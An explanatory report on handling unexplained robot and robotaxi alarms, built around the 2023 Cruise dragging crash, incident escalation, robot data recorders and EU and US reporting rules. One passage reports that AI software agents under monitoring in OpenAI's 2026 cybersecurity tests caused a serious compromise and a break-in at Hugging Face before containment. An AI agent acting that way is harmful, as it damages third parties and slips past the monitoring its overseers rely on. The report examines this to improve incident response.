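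An operator who responds late can still prevent further harm. She can keep a robot from moving while someone is trapped, call for medical help, or stop other robots with the same fault. Remote help can also be a safeguard against harms that develop slowly, such as a late delivery of medicine or a blocked ambulance, provided that the advice is right. Markey's office describes a case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, although Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe suggestions.

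Whether an operator is a safeguard can therefore depend on how clear her alerts are. The hospital robot stopped at 14:10, and a patient's bed has to come through the corridor at 14:25. If the operator supervises 24 robots and each alert takes her one minute, she will deal with this one within three minutes on average. If unexplained alerts take her two minutes each, the average rises to more than 18 minutes, and the bed will probably arrive before she has dealt with the alert.

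## How an unclear trigger misleads escalation

An operator who can't explain an alert usually passes it to someone with more authority who has seen less of the evidence. This went badly at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Word of the dragging took more than six hours to spread through the company.

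Two firms investigated what happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors to establish who knew what, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and drew safety lessons in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### The wrong label

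At 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped in under two seconds and stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Then it set off again to pull over, with the woman underneath, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

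Exponent traces the second movement to a wrong label. After a collision, the car's software estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. Just before this collision, the car's laser scanners detected little of the woman except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but this side impact triggered a pullover into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place.

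Another alarm ended the dragging. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. A person under the car had caused the mismatch. The alarm did not identify her, but stopping was still the right response. Cruise's cars could otherwise travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

### Who knew what, and when

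| Time | What happened | What people knew about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | Remote staff in Arizona connect within about five seconds, while the car is still pulling over | Two of them see or hear parts of it, according to later interview notes |
| 9:32 | The car sends a 14-second video | The video ends before the second movement |
| 9:49 | The incident team rates the crash "Sev-1", a minor collision | No sign that the team knows |
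| 10:17 | More contractors reach the scene | One sees blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car |
| 11:31 | Cruise raises the rating to "Sev-0", for major incidents | No conclusive evidence that any employee knows |
| 12:16 a.m. | Press staff draft a line that the car stopped immediately after the impact | They do not know the line is wrong |
| 2:14 | The full 45-second video is ready | Nobody receives a notification |
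| 3:45 | An engineer posts that the car moved with the woman underneath | 77 employees are in the channel |
| 6:00 | The crisis team meets, with over 100 people present | The meeting discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 | Staff receive a link to the full video | Anyone who opens it can see the dragging |
| 6:45 | Senior leaders meet | They discuss the dragging and leave the public statement as it is |

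The first row is the most important and the least certain. Cruise interviewed its remote staff on 10 and 12 October. According to the interviewer's notes, one had seen the pedestrian land on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this, because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply. The notes indicate that the staff saw and heard enough to suspect dragging, but they don't show that anyone realized the pedestrian was being dragged. They therefore support a slightly weaker claim than Koopman's conclusion that the remote staff seem to have known of the dragging essentially at once.

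The engineer who posted at 3:45 was Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity. He worked it out from a recording that the car generates for remote staff within seconds of a collision. The recording had therefore existed for more than six hours, and Quinn Emanuel found no employee who had looked at it before him.

Most of the people involved relied on videos, and Cruise had several.

| Length | What it shows | Who saw it |
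|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The collision only | Remote staff |
| 14 seconds | The collision, but not the second movement | Cruise staff and the police |
| 21 seconds | The 14-second video, slowed down | Journalists |
| 4 seconds | The Nissan hitting the woman, without the Cruise car in view | Probably nobody outside Cruise |
| 12 seconds | The Nissan's impact and the woman landing in front of the Cruise car | Probably nobody outside Cruise |
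| 45 seconds | Nine camera views, with the dragging visible in one | City officials; federal and state regulators at various times |

Only the last of these shows the dragging. A careful manager who checked the "stopped immediately" line against the 14-second video at midnight would have found nothing to contradict it.

### Labels travelled faster than evidence

A label such as "Sev-1" fits in a pager message, so it reached people across the country within 20 minutes. The evidence was slower at every step. Staff could copy the full video only after the police let them take the car away. The car marked that video as high priority, but the notification went out only after all the other data finished uploading, which took another four hours and 14 minutes. The contractor at the scene had over 100 photos and videos on his phone. Someone told him to bring the phone in instead of posting the files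 to the usual channel, probably to protect the woman's privacy. The files reached Cruise's incident database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 onwards, but its records don't show whether any of them looked at the pictures.

It is less clear how the first human label arose. According to notes from a meeting the next morning, Wood said the car pulled over because remote staff had classed the crash as a "minor collision". That can't be the whole explanation, because the car set off again 1.83 seconds after the impact and chose the manoeuvre by itself. Koopman takes the same label as the basis for the Sev-1 rating, though he also calls the rating unexplained. Neither investigation shows that the car's side-impact label appeared on the remote staff's screens. If it did, one wrong estimate of a leg's position helped keep the crash at the lower rating for almost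 two hours.

The later steps in the escalation are better documented. At each one, someone passed on a summary that they had not checked or could not check. The clearest example is a report that Cruise owed the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ten days after the crash. A paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this as the answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. By then, it had been common knowledge at Cruise for a week that the car had dragged her.

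### What Cruise told officials

Cruise briefed four groups of officials on 3 October. It planned to play the full video and wait for questions, on the theory that the video would "speak for itself".

| Officials | What they saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that kept freezing, and that Wood once paused at the impact and did not restart | No |
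| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, as many as six times | Yes, after an official asked about it |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case the regulators asked about it, but nobody raised it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. Its written report, filed an hour later, left out the dragging.

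The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended say they played the full version, although one remembers it as the DMV does. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Some staff later reported hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

A fifth regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, got a phone call that did not mention the dragging. Cruise's employee says he offered to show the video, but the commission's analyst says he didn't.

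The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the car had behaved unsafely and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce.

### Was it the label or the leadership?

Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. The lack of coordination is much the same as teams passing each other unchecked summaries. The other four explanations compete with this one, and the timing helps to tell them apart.

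Bad information explains most of what Cruise did until 3:45 a.m. The staff who wrote that the car had stopped immediately seem to have believed it. A better attitude to regulators would not have helped them, since they knew of nothing to disclose.

This explanation is much weaker from 6:45 a.m. onwards, because by then senior leaders knew about the dragging and could watch it. They still let press staff repeat the "stopped immediately" line to journalists well into the afternoon. Vogt and others had focused since the night before on showing that the Nissan was to blame. Letting staff repeat the line was a choice, as was saying nothing when the video froze in front of NHTSA.

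Some people who spoke to officials still lacked the facts. Two of the four Cruise employees at the 3:30 meeting had never seen the full video and learned of the second movement along with the officials. The chief legal officer says he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the movement. These accounts come from people with reputations to protect, but the two employees' surprise is at least consistent with how little the teams told each other.

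The early mistake also made the later choice harder. According to one person interviewed, the senior leaders kept the midnight public statement because they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing what it had already agreed on. If the crash had been described correctly at 9:49 p.m., they would have had no false claim to defend the next morning. Bad information seems to explain what went wrong that night, and bad leadership most of what went wrong the next day.

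Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees set out to mislead regulators, noting that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to the city. But Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and it interviewed no regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The timeline relies largely on messages written at the time, so it deserves more confidence than the conclusion about intent.

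### A comparison from software agents

The AI company OpenAI faced similar decisions in 2026, when its monitors raised alerts about software agents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reports that the first alert came on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a particular test, and the responders on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.

A second alert followed on 5 July. This time, responders found signs of a serious compromise and took the affected system offline the same day. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of some of the activity, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI detected more suspicious activity on 19 July and began containment on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert. By then, there had been a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

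Staff found out which test had set off the June alert, so it was not opaque in the usual sense. But they still didn't know how serious the activity could become. People can close an investigation too early if they assume that identifying the trigger also establishes the potential severity.

### Why people hesitate

People have understandable reasons not to act on an alarm they can't explain. No experiment seems to have measured how much each reason matters for robot alarms, but all of them appear in these cases.

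When someone halts a robot, everyone can see the blocked corridor, the delayed medicines and who halted it, but nobody sees the harm that stopping prevented. At 12:40 p.m. on the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

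This argument had some basis, since the crash was the first in over five million miles in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. But that record mainly showed that such collisions were rare. It gave almost no evidence of what a car would do after the next one, and in the only example so far, the car had behaved terribly.

Acting on an unexplained alarm is also hard to defend to a superior. Suppose one in 60 of the hospital monitor's alarms is real. Checking every alarm can still be worthwhile if a real one may involve an injury, but a manager who does so will seem to have wasted her time on 59 of every 60, and she can't say what she was worried about. A manager who always releases the robot without checking has an 85% chance of getting through ten alarms without a mistake, since (59/60)¹⁰ is about 0.85. If their employer judges them on a few weeks' results, the manager who never checks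 will usually look better.

Finally, people can usually find a familiar, harmless explanation for an alarm. The hospital's staff have seen the robot stop for posters and mirrors before. At OpenAI, the activity came from a test of hacking skills. Some alarming behaviour is normal in such a test, which may have made the June alert look less serious. Such explanations are usually right, and repeated false alarms make people readier to accept them. They are dangerous because they fit nearly any alarm, real or false.

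### Rules that do not wait for the trigger

A hospital can decide in advance what its staff will do when nobody knows what set off an alarm. The operator then doesn't have to justify each stop, because she is following a rule. Nobody seems to have tested the five rules below on robot alarms. Koopman's lessons support several of them, but he drew those lessons from a single crash.

**An alarm should be graded by the worst harm that nobody has ruled out.** Cruise's remote staff knew that a car had hit a pedestrian, and the worst plausible harm was that she was underneath it. Under this rule, the crash would have had the top rating from the start instead of two hours later. Koopman adds that remote staff should alert emergency services whenever they have any reason to suspect an injury. He found no sign that Cruise did so, and a bystander called them.

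The drawback is that almost every unexplained alarm starts at the top grade, which soon becomes meaningless unless the operator can quickly downgrade alarms. The operator can rule out a trapped person from a picture that shows clear floor all around and underneath the robot, but not from an empty front-camera view.

Staff should be able to record a trigger as "unknown", and that entry should have its own response instead of defaulting to the mildest one. Cruise's software did something similar when it could not classify an object it had hit, and treated the object as a person. Exponent concludes that the car's trouble recognising the woman therefore did not contribute to the dragging. The software had no such safeguard for her position, and settled on "side" when its tracking was poor. This is only one crash, but the comparison is unusually direct because the same software handled both uncertainties.

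An operator in a hurry may also pick the "unknown" category to avoid looking at the video, and unknown cases can pile up with nobody working on them. Each case needs a named person who must, by a set date, either find the trigger or explain why it can't be found.

The operator should have a time limit for finding the trigger, such as five minutes. If she can't find it by then, the robot should stay stopped until someone has looked at it in person. This prevents her from releasing it simply because she has run out of ideas.

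The delay can cause serious problems. The hospital robot stopped at 14:10, so the limit would expire at 14:15. A porter who needs ten minutes would finish at 14:25, just as the patient's bed arrives. In a busy corridor, the limit should be shorter, and the porter should be allowed to push the robot aside after checking underneath. If many robots stop at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut, there won't be enough porters.

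Koopman proposes a related rule for cars, that they wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision before moving. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within about five seconds, so a ten-second wait would have given them a chance to intervene while barely delaying traffic. But staff who took the crash for a minor collision could still have let the car pull over.

The operator should be able to stop any robot at once without permission, but restarting it after an unexplained alarm should need a second person's agreement, so that the cautious choice is the easier one. Stopping the whole fleet is more disruptive. If the hospital's 400 daily deliveries are spread evenly over 24 hours, stopping every robot for an hour delays about 17 of them, some of which may be urgent medicines. One compromise is to let the operator stop the fleet for 15 minutes, which delays about four deliveries,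 and require the manager to decide within that time whether to extend the stop.

Koopman likewise recommends that companies stand down their fleets after a major event. But permission to stop won't help on its own if the operator believes the alarm is harmless. OpenAI's responders looked into the June alert and advised against stopping. The rule also fails if managers criticise people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, because operators will soon learn to ask first.

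Everyone who receives the escalated alert should get the raw evidence with the summary, including the camera picture, the video and the log, and a note of what they do not cover. A note such as "Video ends 3 seconds after impact" would have warned Cruise's press staff not to write about what the car did next. The clip should run until the robot has stopped for good, and a person who was watching should add what they saw. For more than a week, nobody at Cruise seems to have asked the remote staff what they saw.

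This rule has the best indirect support, since experiments on other tasks suggest that people rely less on a wrong answer when they can easily check it. Similarly, in Cruise's own meetings, the officials who had a clear view of the full video asked about the dragging, and most of those who saw it badly did not. But viewers can miss evidence when it comes without a summary. Several people at the DMV meeting reportedly looked away from the screen in shock, and nobody told them what they had missed. The summary has to include "the car moved again with her underneath", and the video has to be there to confirm it.

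Watching a 45-second video takes longer than reading "Sev-1", and hospital footage may compromise patients' privacy by showing them in distress. The hospital can restrict who may open the files, but it should decide who has access beforehand. At Cruise, the contractor's photos took hours to reach the incident database.

Rules also need to be short enough to follow under pressure. Cruise had a written playbook for its most serious incidents, but according to one employee, staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice. A hospital could practice by putting a dummy under a stopped robot, sending the operator only "norm violation, score 0.93", and measuring how long it takes for someone with authority over the whole fleet to see a picture of the dummy. The equivalent step at Cruise took about nine hours.

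## Records and legal duties when the cause is unknown

Because the car had saved a recording, Cruise's engineer could work out six hours after the crash that it had dragged the pedestrian. An unexplained alarm can also be explained later, but only if the robot has kept the right data. Video alone is rarely enough for a learned monitor, because an engineer has to recompute the monitor's score with different inputs to see which ones raised it.

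| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data from before and after the alarm | Seeing what was near the robot and how it moved |
| The monitor's inputs, score and threshold | Finding which input pushed the score over |
| Versions and settings of the policy and the monitor | Replaying the alarm on the same software |
| The random numbers the policy used | Getting the same plans in the replay |
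| The alert exactly as the operator saw it | Checking whether the message left out the trigger or misnamed it |
| The operator's actions, with times | Separating what the robot did from what a person made it do |

The recording has to start early enough to include the data the monitor used. At ten frames a second, the longest averages in Ahmed and colleagues' monitor cover more than six seconds, so saving the 30 seconds before the alarm would leave a good margin. The recording should continue until somebody releases the robot, unlike Cruise's 14-second video, which ended before the car moved again.

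### A flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a similar recorder in robots that interact with people. This recorder stores sensor data, motor commands, actual movements and the robot's decisions, all with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.

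The draft requires each operating record to contain little more than the time and a checksum. Camera pictures, motor positions, decisions and the reasons for decisions are all optional. In the draft's example, the reason recorded for a robot's left turn is "obstacle detected". The draft has no standard field for a monitor's score or threshold, although manufacturers can define their own fields.

Winfield and colleagues suggest storing motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and camera pictures every ten seconds or less often. These rates are too slow to check the speed rule in the earlier example, where a person was within 1.5 metres of the robot between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. A recorder sampling at 0 and 2 seconds would show the person 2.0 metres away and then 1.6 metres away, with no sign of a breach. The rates are only suggestions, so a manufacturer can choose faster ones.

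When the recorder's memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft's example recorder holds 400 records. At the suggested rates it would write 36 a minute and fill up in about 11 minutes, so everything from before the hospital's 14:10 alarm would be gone by 14:22. A real recorder would have far more memory, but the draft does not require it to protect the records around an alarm. The software should copy those records elsewhere as soon as the alarm goes off.

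The checksum can reveal accidental damage but can't reliably detect deliberate edits, because the draft uses a non-cryptographic hash and anyone who changes a record can calculate a matching checksum. If the hospital and the supplier disagree about what happened, a digital signature or a copy held by someone else would be better evidence.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers transparency more broadly. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described the draft. The standard treats transparency as something an assessor can measure and test, and it defines separate levels for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot can therefore reach a high level for one group and a low level for another, for example by giving investigators a complete log but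 showing its operator only the number 0.93. The final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), is not binding by itself, but a hospital can require a certain level in its purchase contract.

### The cost in storage and privacy

Each camera picture in the draft's example takes 307,200 bytes. At ten pictures a second, a robot that recorded all day would produce about 265 gigabytes. Saving only one minute around each of the hospital's 20 daily alarms would take 3.7 gigabytes a day for the whole fleet, or about 675 gigabytes over six months, which fits on one ordinary disk.

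If a robot saves data only around alarms, a violation that the monitor misses leaves no record. Each robot could keep the last hour of pictures (about 11 gigabytes), and staff could have a button that saves them. A nurse who saw the robot startle a patient could then save the pictures even if no alarm went off.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The pictures show patients in corridors and beds, and the draft recorder has an optional field for sound, which could record conversations about their health. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed privacy among the open questions about such recorders, and the later draft has no privacy rules. Blurring faces helps, but it can remove the detail needed to tell a nurse from a poster of one. The hospital could blur the operator's copy, lock away the original for investigators, and delete it on a fixed date. The hospital could probably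 leave out sound, since few of its forty norms depend on it.

### Which robots the EU AI Act covers

Most duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems. One group of these systems covers sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and employment, and the other covers certain AI in products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment under a law listed in Section A of Annex I.

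Machinery used to be in Section A, so a delivery robot could have been high-risk. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to Section B, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These will correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include logging and human oversight but not the duties to suspend use or report incidents.

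The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI now has a safety function only if its provider, the company responsible for putting it on the market, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only for efficiency or convenience does not count. The same monitor could therefore be a safety component if its provider sells it for protecting patients, but not for avoiding failed deliveries.

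| Robot | Main EU rules | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital delivery robot | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Security robot that identifies people by their faces | AI Act, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with a high-risk safety component | AI Act, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |

The two AI Act dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for most of these duties was 2 August 2026. A delivery robot could still fall under the Act if another law in Section A covers it or if it has a listed use.

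### Duties that depend on what people know

Article 12 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including events that help people identify risks. Providers and deployers (organisations that use the systems) must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. But Article 12 lists specific contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The supplier of a surgical robot might therefore argue that an entry with the time and "norm violation, score 0.93" is enough, while an investigator could reply that this does little to help identify a risk.

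Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. An operator with a stop button and an unexplained alarm can stop the system, but she can hardly interpret its output. Whether such a design violates the article is open to argument, because the requirements depend on what is appropriate and proportionate, and none explicitly says that an alarm must identify what triggered it.

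Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk. One unexplained alarm probably isn't enough when 59 out of 60 are false, and suspending the robots after each of 20 daily alarms would end the service. Ten similar alarms outside the same ward would be a much better reason. But the hospital can only notice that pattern if its records show what the alarms have in common, so alarms with less recorded detail are less likely to give it a reason to act.

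### The deadline in Article 73

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days after it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

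Suppose Article 73 applied to the delivery robot. On 1 March, a nurse finds a patient on the floor with a broken hip, near a robot that has stopped with a score of 0.93.

If a video found on 4 March shows the robot knocking the patient over, the supplier has to report at once. The supplier doesn't need to know what triggered the alarm or why the robot failed to avoid the patient, because the required link is between the AI system and the injury. If there is no video, the robot's position and the alarm might still make a link reasonably likely. The Commission considers an indirect link enough, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins' summary of the draft guidance.

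The deadline is harder to determine when nobody can tell whether the robot was involved. Read literally, the Act gives the supplier until 16 March, 15 days after people became aware of the injury. But Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, says the deadlines start only when the provider both knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act gives this reading some support, since it defines a serious incident as one that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. A supplier could argue that it knows about a broken hip but not yet about a "serious incident". If nobody can explain the alarm, the supplier might then postpone the report indefinitely.

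The stricter reading seems better, because "in any event" would otherwise add very little. The Act also lets providers send an incomplete first report, which mainly helps a supplier that is still missing information. A cautious supplier would report by 16 March and state that the cause is unknown.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a learned policy, this probably rules out updating the only copy of the software involved, since that could make it impossible to replay the alarm.

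Article 73 will apply in full to fairly few robots. Machinery and cars are mostly outside the Act, and for medical devices Article 73 requires reports only about infringements of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

### Duties that start with an event

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads, whether or not the automated driving system caused them. The rule applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so a company must report a crash even if the system switched off a second before the impact.

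For driverless vehicles, the company has five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes that damage property generally go into a report due by the 15th of the following month. Both deadlines run from "notice" of the crash, which includes unverified allegations. A company missing some of the information must send what it has, explain what is missing, and update a five-day report when it learns something materially new. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

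A deadline doesn't guarantee a complete report, as Cruise's omission of the dragging showed. The order also covers only incidents with a physical impact, so the Waymo cars that blocked San Francisco's streets during the power cut would not have been reportable unless they were involved in a crash. The order runs until April 2028. In its 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA requested approval to collect the reports for three more years.

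California's April 2026 rules cover some of what the federal order leaves out. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), manufacturers must report system failures, vehicle immobilizations and collisions, and the required details depend on their permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* also lists hard braking, and describes licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Since 1 July, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice that the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours.

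An immobilization report is the closest fit for an alarm that cannot identify its trigger, because a stopped vehicle is easy to count even when nobody knows why it stopped. These reports show a regulator where and how often vehicles get stuck, but they can accumulate without explanations, and somebody still has to find the cause.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Would an alarm without injury count? |
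|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think that use may present a risk | Possibly, if alarms form a pattern |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a known or likely link, or 15 days' awareness | No |
| US federal order | A crash with automation on shortly before or during it | No |
| California's rules | A failure, immobilization, hard braking or collision | Yes, if the vehicle is immobilized |

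### The hospital robot's alarm at ten past two

Suppose the hospital is in the EU and its robot went on the market in 2028, before the new AI requirements for machinery applied. The alarm at 14:10 has no known trigger, and nobody is hurt.

The Machinery Regulation contains two logging duties. The robot must be able to log interventions and safety-software versions uploaded after sale, and to keep that log for five years after each upload. If it has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works with varying levels of autonomy, it must also record data about the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep that data available for one year. It isn't clear whether this second duty covers a policy that was trained before the sale and no longer changes. Even if it does, a supplier could argue that the robot needs to record only the score, not the camera picture.

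Both kinds of log exist only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. The logging requirements do not give the hospital a right to read the logs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires information needed to control a machine to be "unambiguous and easily understood", without overloading the operator. An alert that reads "Norm violation, score 0.93" is hard to reconcile with that, but a supplier might reply that the operator only needs to know that the robot has stopped.

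None of the reporting rules described here would require the hospital to tell anyone outside about this one alarm. Article 73 doesn't cover the robot, and the American rules are for road vehicles. If the robot had injured somebody, laws on workplace accidents or patient safety might apply.

The rules also don't expressly require anyone to save the alert as the operator saw it, to find the trigger, or to report after a certain number of unexplained alarms. The hospital could cover these points in its contract with the supplier. For example, the contract could require the supplier to hand over the data around any alarm within a day, keep the old software until both sides have closed the case, and send a monthly count of stops whose trigger is still unknown.
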